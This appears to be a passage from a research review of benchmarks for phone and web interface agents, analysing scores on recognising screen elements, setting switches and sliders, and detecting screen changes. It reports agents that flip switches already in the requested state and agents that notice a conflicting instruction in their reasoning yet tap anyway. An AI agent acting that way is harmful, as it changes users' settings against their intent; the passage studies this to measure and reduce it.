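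For the other models, the relevant tasks are those for which the model lacked the knowledge, and the 39 tasks can include only a limited number of these. If a model lacked the knowledge for ten tasks and failed all ten, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten in a row about one time in twenty. The knowledge questions are also imperfect evidence of what a model knows. An agent can sometimes learn what it doesn't know by trying, for example by tapping an unfamiliar icon, looking at the result and going back.

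A weaker claim fits the evidence better: some failures come from missing knowledge, and supplying that knowledge repairs some of them.

### Evidence from phones

In *MUIAnno*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can list everything on an iPhone screen. Six annotators with design experience marked 27,367 elements with boxes on 1,000 screens from 38 apps, and gave each element one of 36 labels, such as "switch", "checkbox" or "status dot". Each model saw a screenshot and one worked example, and had to return a label and a box for every visible element.

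GPT-5.4 found 75% of the elements, and 65% of the elements it listed were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.55, and two models with downloadable weights about 0.42 and 0.45. Screens had 27 elements on average, so GPT-5.4 missed about seven per screen.

The model may have seen and named some of those seven correctly, because the scoring requires an accurate box as well as the right label. The overlap between the model's box and the annotators' box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can therefore be off sideways by at most a third of its width, which is 100 pixels for a card 300 pixels wide but only 10 for an icon 30 pixels wide. Parvez and colleagues found that models most often missed or misplaced small elements such as icons and status indicators, but this rule would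 produce that pattern even if models recognised them perfectly.

The labels are also basic. A model gets credit for calling a symbol an "icon" without knowing what it does, and for finding a "switch" without recognizing whether it is on. MUIAnno therefore measures how completely a model identifies the parts of a phone screen, a skill that precedes most interface knowledge.

*GUI-CEval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers more of what a phone agent needs to know. A team from the phone maker Xiaomi collected screens from 201 popular Chinese apps on real phones, tablets and folding devices. They wrote 4,194 questions and 4,028 agent tasks, which include finding elements, matching recorded actions and completing tasks on a live device. The perception questions describe an element by its appearance, position or function, and the model picks the matching region from four marked ones. Other questions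 ask which app is open, whether the page is an advert, a payment page or a permission request, and whether the user can operate a certain element.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the best perception score, 82.3%, but completed only 26.9% of the live tasks. No model completed more than a third of them. When models had to check whether an action or sequence of actions was correct, none scored above 21.0%.

Models that knew more about a screen did not reliably complete more tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.3% on perception and 9.2% on live tasks, while the smaller 3B version scored 65.6% and 27.7%. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures and 0 would mean no relation. With so few models, a correlation this small could easily arise by chance. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute scores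 are out of date.

Shrinking the screenshots lowered perception and planning scores more than most others, and both collapsed at one sixth of the original width and height. Some apparent ignorance of Chinese apps could therefore be due to image size.

One result in GUI-CEval looks more like misapplied knowledge. Agents usually start a test from the home screen, where the first step is normally to open the right app. Li, Liu and colleagues also started them inside an unrelated car app. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's success rate fell from 27.7% to zero, and UI-TARS-7B-SFT's fell from 29.6% to 21.7%. These agents may have learned a routine for starting tasks without learning when it applies. But MiMo-VL-RL did slightly better from the car app (20.3%) than from the home screen (17.2%). The researchers suspect that its training on long recordings of Chinese apps helped.

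### How much a description of the screen helps

Li, Guo and colleagues built UI Comprehension-Bench to measure in a single test how well models find an element, understand it and use it. Its 26,207 samples come from phones, websites and desktop programs, and each has an instruction, a screenshot and the correct action. Software marked every element it could identify, about 60 per screen. GPT-4o then picked out those that mattered for the task, about two per screen, and described what they do.

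Models get separate scores for locating the key elements, describing their function and using them. The overall score is the product of the three, which makes it look very low. A model that scored 80% on each would get 51% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.8% for location, 27.5% for description and 29.1% for use, which gives 3.7% overall.

Two of the parts are hard to interpret even on their own. The location score is 100% minus the distance from the target as a percentage of the screen's diagonal. No point on the screen is more than half a diagonal from the centre, so a model that always pointed there would score at least 50%. GPT-4o scored 22.5%, and several other models scored just below 50%, probably in part because they often failed to give a location in the required format. The description score measures how similar a model's wording is to GPT-4o's, so a correct description in different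 words may lose points.

In a second, more informative experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues added descriptions of the key elements to the input and measured step accuracy on the hard part of AndroidControl, the collection of recorded Android tasks.

| Model | No description | Correct description | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% | 48.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.6% | 72.3% | 49.6% |
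| GUI-Owl-7B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 35.8% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 18.3% | 45.1% | 16.7% |

The gains of 16 to 27 points may overstate how many wrong steps are caused by a lack of understanding, because GPT-4o knew the correct action when it chose which elements to describe. It selected only about two elements out of 60, so the descriptions reveal roughly where to tap, even if the model learns nothing about what those elements do. A fairer test would describe every element on the screen, or have GPT-4o choose without knowing the answer.

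False descriptions lowered the models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.0 points. Either the models mostly relied on the screenshot rather than the text, or the false descriptions were about elements the models would not have used anyway.

### What training on interface tasks does

Developers often take a general vision-language model and train it further on recorded interface tasks. Shi and colleagues argue that this training improves reasoning, planning and grounding but adds little new knowledge. Their results allow one direct comparison, between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was trained from it.

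The extra training helped with tasks close to an agent's work. The score for recognising which type of action caused a change rose from 50.6% to 59.1%, and the score for judging completion rose from 17.0% to 39.8%. But the score for identifying what controls do fell from 67.8% to 59.5%, a drop somewhat larger than sampling error would explain. The score for choosing the screen that follows an action fell from 52.6% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four screens.

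A score at the level of guessing could mean that the model had lost the knowledge, or that it no longer handled the question properly. Shi and colleagues found signs of the second in its outputs. Its reasoning sometimes supported one option while its answer gave another. It overlooked the red marks in the image and answered from general knowledge. They also found frequent mistakes about colour, number and length, which suggest that some of its ability to read images had declined too.

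GUI-CEval reports a more extreme case, in which UI-TARS-7B-SFT scored 58.9% on perception questions but UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a version trained further on preferred and rejected actions, scored 3.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the DPO version must often have failed to give a usable answer. It still found elements almost as well as the SFT version (85.0% against 87.4%) and completed nearly as many live tasks (28.3% against 29.6%). It apparently kept what it needed to operate those apps, and a question-based test would have badly underestimated that ability.

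The TongUI models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained further on recordings derived from online tutorials. After this training, the 7B model's perception score fell from 75.3% to 47.3%, while its live success rate rose slightly, from 9.2% to 11.4%. The 3B model declined on both measures, from 65.6% to 34.7% in perception and from 27.7% to 10.8% in live success. The extra training seems to have removed an ability that the smaller model needed. Since the test uses Chinese apps, a weaker command of Chinese may be part of the reason.

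Training that explicitly rewards understanding interface elements seems to do better. Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models to locate the key elements, describe their function and then choose an action. The 7B version's step accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 53.6% to 76.3%, a larger gain than when it was given correct descriptions in its input. When the researchers added the rewards one at a time, rewarding good descriptions on top of location and use raised step accuracy by 11.1 points for the 3B model and 13.7 for the 7B model.

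This is the best evidence here that training can add usable interface knowledge. But AndroidControl also supplied some of the training data, so part of the improvement may come from practice on similar apps and tasks. Testing on apps absent from the training data would better show how far the knowledge generalizes.

### Looking up what the model doesn't know

Training data can't stay current for every app. When Twitter became X, its icon changed but its basic functions did not, and an agent trained on old screenshots could fail to recognise the app. *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving a phone agent two stores of knowledge that it can search while it works.

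One store holds small pictures of interface elements, each with a description of its function, such as "click the search icon to start searching". The other holds general workflows, such as the steps for finding and installing an app. When a user gives an instruction, the agent retrieves workflows for similar tasks and uses them to break the instruction into smaller steps. If a step involves a particular element, the agent retrieves pictures of elements with a matching function and compares them with the screen. The first picture store came from three collections of recorded Android tasks and has 41,009 entries.

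After a successful task, the software adds new pictures and workflows. To decide which of several relevant entries to use, it considers when each was created and calculates a retention score,

R = exp(−g / n),

where n is how often the agent has retrieved the entry, and g is how far the memory's overall counter has advanced since the last time. An entry with ten retrievals and a gap of 20 has a score of 0.14, while one with two retrievals and the same gap has a score of less than 0.0001. Popular entries therefore fade slowly. This is useful if they are popular because they work, but it could also keep a familiar old icon near the top after an app has changed, which may be why the ranking considers age as well.

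On the AndroidWorld benchmark, which runs in an Android emulator, the agent completed 42.6% of tasks. Three other agents that used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, completed 41.0%, 34.4% and 32.8%. These percentages are consistent with 26, 25, 21 and 20 successes on a set of 61 tasks. If the set was that size, the agent completed only one more task than the second-best agent and six more than the weakest.

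In tests on recorded tasks, the workflows helped more than the pictures. On Amex, one of the three collections, step accuracy was 59.7% without either store, 60.2% with the pictures, 62.3% with the workflows and 62.8% with both. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have added so little because these tests contain few icons that the model can't already identify. The larger gain from workflows is consistent with the OSWorld experiment, in which written plans helped a desktop agent.

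Retrieved knowledge can also be misapplied. When the recorded tasks came from apps or task types that the store didn't cover, workflows sometimes slightly lowered the Qwen agent's accuracy. A workflow for a task in one app may be wrong for a similar task in another. In another AndroidWorld experiment, the agent started with knowledge from Amex alone and completed 31.1% of tasks. After three rounds of adding its own experience, it completed 41.0%, and by then only 18% of the pictures and 26% of the workflows it retrieved came from Amex. Much of this gain could come from repeating the same tasks. That is useful for a user with regular habits, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do better on new requests.

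None of these experiments tests the problem that Sun and colleagues start from, because AndroidWorld uses fixed versions of its apps, so no icon changes between rounds. A direct test would fill the store using one version of an app, update the app, and then measure how many of the old entries still help.

Tutorial videos could fill some gaps without the agent having to complete the task first. *VG-GUI-Bench* tests this idea by showing the model frames from a YouTube tutorial, such as one on changing a Discord password, along with its earlier actions and the current phone screen. The model must work out how far along the task is and choose the next action. A video made for an older version of the app would show the wrong buttons, and the agent would have to notice the difference.

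## Misreading and mis-setting controls

A user who asks an agent to turn on Bluetooth may not know that it is already on. The agent should then leave the switch alone, but many agents tap it anyway. Shi and colleagues' questions about states can show whether a model can name a control's state, but checking whether it acts on that state takes a different test, in which some instructions require no tap.

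### Switches and checkboxes

*See, Think, Act* introduced such a test, the state control benchmark. The researchers took phone screenshots from six public collections, keeping those whose instructions contained words such as "turn on" or "disable". Software marked the clickable elements, and two vision-language models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, separately judged whether each one was a toggle (a switch, a checkbox or a button with two lasting states), whether it was on or off, and what it controlled. The researchers kept the 40,918 toggles on which both models agreed.

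Each toggle gives two items with opposite instructions. If the screenshot shows notifications switched on, the right action is to tap the switch when told to turn them off, and to report the task as completed when told to turn them on. The researchers kept 8,184 items for testing, split evenly between the two kinds, and used the rest for training.

A tap is correct if it lands on the toggle or no more than 4% of the screen's size from the labelled point. Tests of phone agents often allow 14%, which could count a tap on a neighbouring switch as correct on a crowded settings page. The main score is the share of all items with the right action and, for taps, the right place. Two other measures apply to items that need no tap: needless taps, which can land anywhere on the screen, and needless flips, which hit the toggle and so undo what the user wanted.

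OS-Atlas-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, tapped the right toggle in 52.1% of the items that needed a tap. It reported completion in 35.8% of those that didn't. Since the test has equal numbers of both, its overall score is

(52.1 + 35.8) / 2 = 43.95%.

OS-Atlas-7B chose the right type of action in 67.2% of items, regardless of where its taps landed. An agent that always taps would get 50% without looking at the switch, so the model's choices did depend somewhat on the switch's state. On a scale where that 50% counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, the model scores 34.

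An agent that never taps and always reports completion would also choose the right type of action half the time. Because it never has to choose where to tap, its overall score would be 50%, higher than five of the nine models tested, including GPT-5. Such an agent would never change a setting, so the overall score alone is a poor measure of how useful an agent is.

When no tap was needed, OS-Atlas-7B tapped somewhere in 64.1% of items and flipped the toggle in 28.7%. The second figure better reflects the harm to users, but it may be too low because on many Android settings pages, a tap anywhere along a row flips its switch, and the benchmark would count some of those taps as misses.

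### Good decisions and bad aim

The commercial models had lower overall scores than OS-Atlas-7B, mostly because their taps landed in the wrong place.

| Model | Tap needed: tapped anywhere | Tap needed: tapped the right toggle | No tap needed: tapped anywhere | No tap needed: flipped the toggle | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 15.3% | 36.1% | 3.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 6.6% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 27.2% |
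| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 21.9% | 60.1% | 9.3% | 30.3% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5% | 52.1% | 64.1% | 28.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 lost about 63 of the 100 available points. It lost about 38 by tapping in the wrong place when a tap was needed and 18 by tapping when no tap was needed. It lost the other 7 on premature reports of completion and on other actions, such as scrolling. Misplaced taps accounted for 62% of GPT-4o's losses and 55% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 chose correctly between tapping and stopping 75.4% of the time, more often than OS-Atlas-7B.

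The test itself may have caused some of the misplaced taps. The researchers gave the commercial models a prompt written for another model, UI-TARS. The prompt asks for coordinates without stating their scale, but the scoring used a scale of 0 to 1000. A model that found the switch but answered in pixels would usually have missed, and the published results don't show how often this happened. The later GPT-5.5 did far better on phone icons in the GUI-Lens tests, so aim this poor is probably not typical of newer models.

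Better aim would also make needless taps more harmful. GPT-5's rate of needless flips was only 3.0%, largely because it aimed poorly. Even when a tap was needed, only about one in six of its taps hit the toggle. With perfect aim and the same decisions, it could have flipped up to 36% of the switches it should have left alone.

### Tapping in spite of the state

A model that taps a switch needlessly may have mistaken "on" for "off", or it may tend to answer "turn on" with a tap, whatever the switch shows. To separate these causes, the researchers told the models the switch's current state in the prompt. In another run, they instead told the models to work out the current and desired states and compare them. The table gives the share of no-tap items in which each model tapped anyway.

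| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told the current state | Told to compare states | After training to compare states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 61.7% | 49.6% | 3.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 3.5% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.4% | 26.8% | 17.8% | not trained |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2% | 28.2% | 23.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7% | 30.0% | 30.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7% | 7.7% | 19.7% | not trained |

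Giving OS-Atlas-7B the control's state hardly changed its actions, and its overall score rose only from 43.95% to 45.2%. Misreading therefore explains few of its needless taps. Qwen-2-VL-72B, a much larger model, made almost two thirds fewer needless taps when given the state, so misreading was probably its main problem. An added sentence may also have little effect on models trained on a fixed prompt format, which could be why both prompts barely changed AgentCPM-GUI-8B's actions.

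Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, found that newer models also often act when they should stop. They rewrote instructions for phone screenshots so that the right response was to stop. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to reply to an email by tapping the back arrow. Others didn't fit the screen, such as one to tap the red button when every button was blue. GPT-5 chose the right action for 76.2% of ordinary instructions but stopped for only 4.4% of the contradictory ones and 1.1% of those that didn't fit the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped for 31.5% of the contradictory instructions and 11.5% of those that didn't fit the screen.

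Adding a prompt to check whether the instruction was feasible raised GPT-5's scores to 50.6% and 48.4%. GPT-5 could evidently recognise many of the conflicts, but without the prompt it either didn't look for them or didn't treat them as a reason to stop. Huang and colleagues also saw agents mention a conflict in their reasoning and then tap anyway. None of their test items involved a switch already in the requested state, so the results support a general bias towards action but don't show how often newer models flip switches needlessly.

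A model can also read a state correctly from a screenshot but report a false one when accompanying text contradicts it. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a screenshot and a text version of the page's underlying structure, edited to disagree with the screenshot. With the screenshot alone, GPT-5.4 read 93% of 120 text values on web pages correctly. With the edited structure added, it gave the false value 55% of the time. Even for values it had read correctly from the screenshot alone, it switched to the false one 51% of the time.

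The structure normally matches the screen and is easier to read than pixels, so trusting it is often sensible, but it can be out of date. Zhang and colleagues found 225 natural disagreements between the structure and the screenshot on 38 live websites. These included clocks and price tickers that changed between the two captures. Some models followed the outdated text on up to 88% of such items. An outdated accessibility tree might also mislead a phone agent about a switch, but this remains untested for on and off values because the phone items asked what an element was or whether it was there. Models relied more on the picture when they had to tell an icon from a switch.

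### Training a model to compare states

*See, Think, Act* mainly proposes training models to compare the current and desired states in writing before they act, a method called state-aware reasoning (StaR). If told to turn on Wi-Fi that is already on, the model would write that the switch is on, that the user wants it on, and that the task is complete.

The researchers trained four small models to reason in this way on the 73,652 training items and recorded phone tasks from three other collections. When a recorded task involved a toggle, they rewrote the reasoning for the step where the person used it. For the other steps, they added a sentence saying that the target toggle wasn't on this screen, to teach the models when to make the comparison.

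Overall scores on the benchmark rose by 15 to 36 points, and all four models ended between 77.6% and 79.7%. Needless flips fell to between 1.0% and 1.6%. The same models scored only 50.1% to 64.4% when prompted to make this comparison. The trained models became slightly more likely to report completion when a tap was needed. For OS-Atlas-7B, this error rose from 1.3% to 4.2%, a small increase compared with the drop in needless flips.

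Most of the remaining errors are taps in the wrong place. After training, OS-Atlas-7B tapped in 95.8% of the items that required a tap but hit the right toggle in only 63.0%.

It is less clear how much the written comparison itself contributes. The researchers retrained OS-Atlas-7B, leaving out one step each time. The model scored 73.4% without writing down the current state and 73.9% without writing down the desired state, compared with 79.7% for the full method. Dropping either step alone therefore preserved about four fifths of the gain over the untrained model. A model can look at a switch without writing down what it sees. But the model also learned something simpler from the training data, that the right response to "turn on" is often to do nothing, and this may account for much of the improvement.

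The full method did have a clear advantage when no tap was needed. The model responded correctly to 96.5% of these items, compared with 84.0% without the current state and 85.6% without the desired one. The researchers didn't train a version to give only the decision without writing down either state, which would have shown how much the reasoning adds.

Another test used 20 tasks in an Android emulator, such as turning off captions in YouTube or an alarm set for 9 a.m. In one example, OS-Atlas-7B was told to turn on Wi-Fi, which was already on. Before training, the model read the switch as off and tapped it, then kept turning Wi-Fi on and off until the task failed. After training, it recognised that Wi-Fi was on and stopped.

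Training raised OS-Atlas-7B's successes from 2 to 11 of the 20 live tasks, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's from 4 to 8.5. Completing half of a two-part task counted as half a success. UI-TARS-7B rose only from 7 to 8, despite gaining 30 points on the screenshot test. OS-Atlas-7B's gain is too large to be luck, but one extra task doesn't show that UI-TARS-7B improved. Only four of the 20 tasks began with the switch already in the requested state. In the other 16, the agent had to find the right page and change something, so the live test mostly measured skills other than leaving a correctly set switch alone.

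### Errors in the labels

These scores depend on labels that two models produced, and some of the labels are wrong. The researchers checked a sample of 100 and found that Qwen-2-VL-72B labelled toggles correctly 81% of the time and GLM-4V 80%. If their mistakes were independent, the labels on which both agreed would be right in about

(0.81 × 0.80) / (0.81 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.20) = 94.5%

of cases. A check of 200 final items found that 91% of the state labels were right. The shortfall could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 95%, but it is also what would happen if the two models sometimes made the same mistake.

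A wrong state label swaps "tap" and "stop" in the answers to both of a toggle's items, so the scoring rewards the wrong action. A model that read every switch correctly would therefore agree with only about 91% of the labels. Yet after training, the four models agreed with 96.3% to 97.5% of the labels that called for no tap, so they must have learned some of the labelling errors.

A rough calculation gives a minimum for how many of the wrong labels the trained OS-Atlas-7B reproduced. Across both kinds of item, it chose the labelled type of action 96.1% of the time, so it disagreed with at most 3.9% of the labels. If 9% of the labels are wrong, it reproduced wrong labels on at least 5.1% of the items, which is more than half of the errors. Its true accuracy in deciding whether to tap would then be between 87% and 95%. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, the low end of the interval, it still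 reproduced at least a fifth of the errors.

A model trained on Qwen-2-VL-72B's labels could learn its errors, because models tend to make mistakes in patterns. If Qwen-2-VL-72B consistently took one style of grey switch for "off", the trained model would learn to do the same. Two of the four trained models, OS-Atlas-7B and UI-TARS-7B, are also built on a smaller version of Qwen-2-VL and may have shared some of its tendencies from the start. The test items come from much the same sources as the training items, and 92% of the test items come from a single collection, Android in the Wild. The trained models' scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they read switches in apps with a different look.

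Wrong labels matter less for untrained models. If the errors are unrelated to how a model behaves, correcting them would lower OS-Atlas-7B's rate of needless taps from 64% to about 60%, and GPT-5's from 36% to about 30%. Qwen-2-VL-72B's lead among the untrained models is harder to judge, because that model helped produce the benchmark's answers. The benchmark may also be easier than real phones, because the researchers dropped toggles on which the two labelling models disagreed, and those probably included many of the hardest to read.

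### Sliders, dates and other exact values

Controls range from switches with two states to brightness sliders that may have a hundred. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could set controls to exact values. Its 2,209 items, 698 of them from phones, cover 23 kinds of control, including sliders, checkboxes, date pickers and dropdown lists. A typical instruction is to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%.

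For each item, the model gives two points on a single screenshot, one for the control's location and one for where to act. When the action is a drag, the second point is where the finger lets go. Annotators drew one box around the whole control and a second around the part the agent has to touch to reach the goal. In the volume example, the second box is a strip about 2% as wide as the screen.

The benchmark has four scores. The first is the share of items in which the model finds the control, and the second is the share in which it hits the relevant part of it. The other two repeat these checks with boxes drawn for the control in its new state, and also require the recorded result to match the goal. Because the images are still, that result comes from the annotations. In almost every published comparison, the strictest score equals the second to the decimal, so it seems to add little beyond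 whether the model's point fell in the right area.

These are the results for phone screens:

| Model | Found the control | Reached the exact goal (strictest score) |
|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 50.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% | 17.6% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 47.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 6.2% |
| ShowUI-2B | 20.3% | 5.2% |
| CogAgent-9B | 17.7% | 1.8% |
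| Jedi-7B | 13.3% | 1.5% |

The two-point gap between UGround-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash is within sampling error for a test of 698 phone items. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and several could rarely even find the control, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current models.

These low scores are weak evidence of state-reading errors, because the standard prompt includes the control's current value as well as the target. For example, the model is told that the volume is at 45.2% and has to work out where on the track 77.7% would be. People usually do this by dragging the slider, watching the number change and correcting it, but Ji and colleagues' prompt rules out trial and error. *ShowUI-π* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier benchmarks, which reduce a drag to its start and end points and leave out what the screen shows in between.

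The results for individual types of control fit this explanation. UGround-7B found 82.1% of sliders but never hit the right position, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found 54.7% and hit the right position on 11.6%. On steppers, which change a value with plus and minus buttons, UGround-7B hit the right part 80.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 70.0%. Switches were also much easier than sliders, at 71.8% and 53.8% respectively. Checkboxes fell in between, at 30.6% and 22.2%, perhaps because they are small.

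In the same breakdown, every model scores zero on date pickers, time pickers and dropdown lists, but this may reflect missing data rather than the persistent weakness that Ji and colleagues describe. The models also scored zero at finding these controls, and it is hard to believe that a model could find four fifths of all sliders but not one dropdown list. The percentages fit a set of 95 sliders and 39 switches, while the full benchmark has 291 sliders and 129 switches, so the breakdown seems to cover only part of the benchmark, possibly a part with no date pickers or dropdown lists. Until someone publishes the missing scores, FineState-Bench gives no usable evidence about setting dates.

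Its boxes are also somewhat uncertain. When two people annotated the same 200 items, the median overlap between their boxes was 83.5% for the whole control but only 68.0% for the part that matters. They agreed on the exact goal value for 88.5% of numeric controls. Some near misses may therefore be matters of opinion.

### What location hints add

To find out why models missed, Ji and colleagues built a Visual Diagnostic Assistant, a second model that describes the target control in words and then draws a box where it predicts the agent should act. The tested model receives the box, the description or both along with its usual input.

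Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on phone screens rose from 17.6% to 29.8% when it received both kinds of hint, the description and the box. With the box alone it rose to 26.1%, and with the description alone it barely changed, reaching 17.9%. OS-Atlas-7B's score rose from 12.8% to 18.9% with hints from Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 15.9% with hints from GPT-4o. ShowUI-2B gained at most about two points.

Ji and colleagues conclude that many failures come from poor localisation. That is plausible, but a box around the place to tap nearly gives the answer, so we would expect accurate boxes to help. More surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained just as much on phone screens from its own hints as from GPT-4o's. Apparently, it could find more of the targets when it had to describe the control and mark its location before answering. Because these model-generated hints were often wrong, the remaining 70% of failures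 don't show how the model would do with perfect location information.

### Newer models on live controls

The newest models with scores on the state control benchmark and FineState-Bench are from 2025. For later models, the closest evidence comes from web pages. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short tasks, such as setting a price range or switching on an option, that cover 97 kinds of web control. The pages are live, so an agent can act, see the result and correct its mistakes within 20 steps. Code then checks the final state.

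The table shows average success rates for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The accessibility-tree version also includes a screenshot.

| Kind of control | Screenshot only | With accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, checkboxes and other fixed choices | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Dates and times | 59.4% | 76.2% |
| Sliders, colour pickers and other continuous values | 56.2% | 53.8% |

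As in FineState-Bench, fixed choices were easier than continuous values, but the scores were far higher. Newer models and the chance to correct mistakes probably both contributed. Sliders with two handles were especially hard. Models averaged 39.9% on them across all the ways they could see and operate the page, while the person who recorded the reference solutions needed about two actions for them.

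The tree helped a lot with dates but not with continuous values. This would make sense if models could already read a slider's value but had trouble changing it. The comparison is confounded, though, because agents with the tree also had to act on elements by their identifiers, while agents with only the screenshot used coordinates, which suit dragging better.

In one failed run, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The meter was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel represented about one percentage point. The agent picked the right meter and moved it, but its drags went too far or not far enough, and it ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%. Guan and colleagues attributed 20.2% of 8,864 failed runs to this kind of poor calibration. That share is uncertain because their software labeled failed slider tasks as calibration errors by default, unless the record of the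 run suggested otherwise. When another model re-examined 20 selected failures, it changed the label for five.

Another 11.6% of the failures occurred because the agent skipped a final confirmation. An agent may pick the right date and see it highlighted but never press "OK", so the date isn't saved. This is closer to a gap in interface knowledge than to a misread state, because the agent can read the calendar correctly and still misunderstand what the highlight means.

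Moderate clutter on the page lowered agents' success by 14.3 points with screenshots alone and by 0.2 points with the tree. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to agents picking the wrong one of several similar controls. Phone settings pages may cause the same confusion because they have long columns of identical switches.

ComponentBench can't show how often newer models flip switches needlessly, because its pages display a success message once a control reaches the requested state. The agent never has to judge for itself whether a switch is already set correctly. A direct test would run current models on the half of the state control benchmark where the correct action is not to tap, using human-checked labels and a clear coordinate scale.

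Models may struggle with sliders partly because they have had little practice at dragging. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) labelled the interactions required by 15,700 tasks from four well-known web collections and found that only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. They then tested ten small models on websites they had built. Dragging and drawing were the weakest skill, with an average success rate of 12.4%, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 such interactions, so the scores of single models mean little, but none scored above 24%. When they trained one of the models on short exercises for each skill, it improved on websites it had never seen, and dragging was among the skills that got better.

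## Recognising what an action changes, and what the screen leaves out

After each action, a phone agent has to compare the new screenshot with the previous one to work out whether the action had the intended effect. Shi and colleagues' interaction questions partly test this skill, but Yang, Shi and colleagues built EvoGUI, published in July 2026, to test only that.

### Three tests of change

Suppose someone opens the Bluetooth page, turns Bluetooth on and connects a pair of headphones, while software saves a screenshot at every step. EvoGUI turns recordings like this into three kinds of question:

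- Ordering: the model gets three to five screenshots in shuffled order and has to restore the original order.
- Naming the action: the model gets two consecutive screenshots and says whether a click, typing or selecting an option led from one to the other. A stricter score also requires the exact text typed or option selected.
- Picking the next screen: the model gets one screenshot and two candidates, and chooses the one that came next.

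EvoGUI has 1,000 questions of each kind. They all come from Mind2Web and WebLINX, two existing collections of recorded website use, so EvoGUI has no phone screens and doesn't test phone gestures such as swipes and long presses.

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested 28 model configurations. The overall score is the average of three chance-corrected scores, including the strict version of the score for naming the action.

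| Model | Ordering | Naming the action | Action and exact text | Picking the next screen | Overall, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.0% | 33.3% | 15.0% | 49.9% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.3% | 75.0% | 65.4% | 83.6% | 60.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 49.4% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 81.9% | 50.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 34.4% | 61.2% | 52.6% | 79.4% | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.1% | 60.4% | 50.9% | 75.4% | 43.4 |
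| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (ByteDance) | 16.2% | 52.2% | 49.3% | 63.4% | 25.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash came first in all three tests by a margin well outside sampling error, but it still got the order wrong in more than 40% of cases. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did poorly despite its extra training on interface tasks, and bigger Qwen models did not always beat smaller ones. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best current models would probably score higher.

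The models used the screenshots to put screens in order. When Yang, Shi and colleagues replaced every screenshot with a black image, Qwen3.5-27B's ordering score fell from 28.1% to 7.4%, which is about chance level.

The scores for naming the action are less trustworthy because the correction for chance is too small. The answer is "click" for 461 of the 1,000 questions. A click has no text to get right, so a model that always answered "click" would score 46.1% even on the strict version, far above the 15.0% used in the correction. Always answering "click" would add about 12 points to the overall score. If the correction used 46.1% instead, Gemini 3 Flash's overall score would be about 53 and GPT-5.4's about 32.

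Many models leaned towards this answer. UI-TARS-1.5-7B recognised 96.3% of the clicks but only 16.7% of the typing, and GPT-5.4 recognised 81.3% of the clicks and 40.8% of the typing. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, at 82.0% and 69.6%.

The models had trouble with typing partly because the images were small. In the main comparison, the researchers shrank every screenshot to at most 512 pixels on its longer side. This would reduce a browser window 1,280 pixels wide to 40% of its width, and newly typed words could easily become illegible. When the researchers doubled the limit for eight Qwen models, all eight improved at naming the action and seven improved at ordering. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 54.8% to 62.5% on the strict action score and from 31.1% to 41.0% on ordering.

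### Confusing the next screen with a later one

Larger images did not reliably help models pick the next screen. Accuracy depended mostly on where the wrong candidate came from. Most models were right at least 95% of the time when it came from an unrelated recording. The best score was 84.1% when it came from the same site or app, and 67.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) when it came from the same recording, at least three steps after the true next screen's starting point. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3% in that last case.

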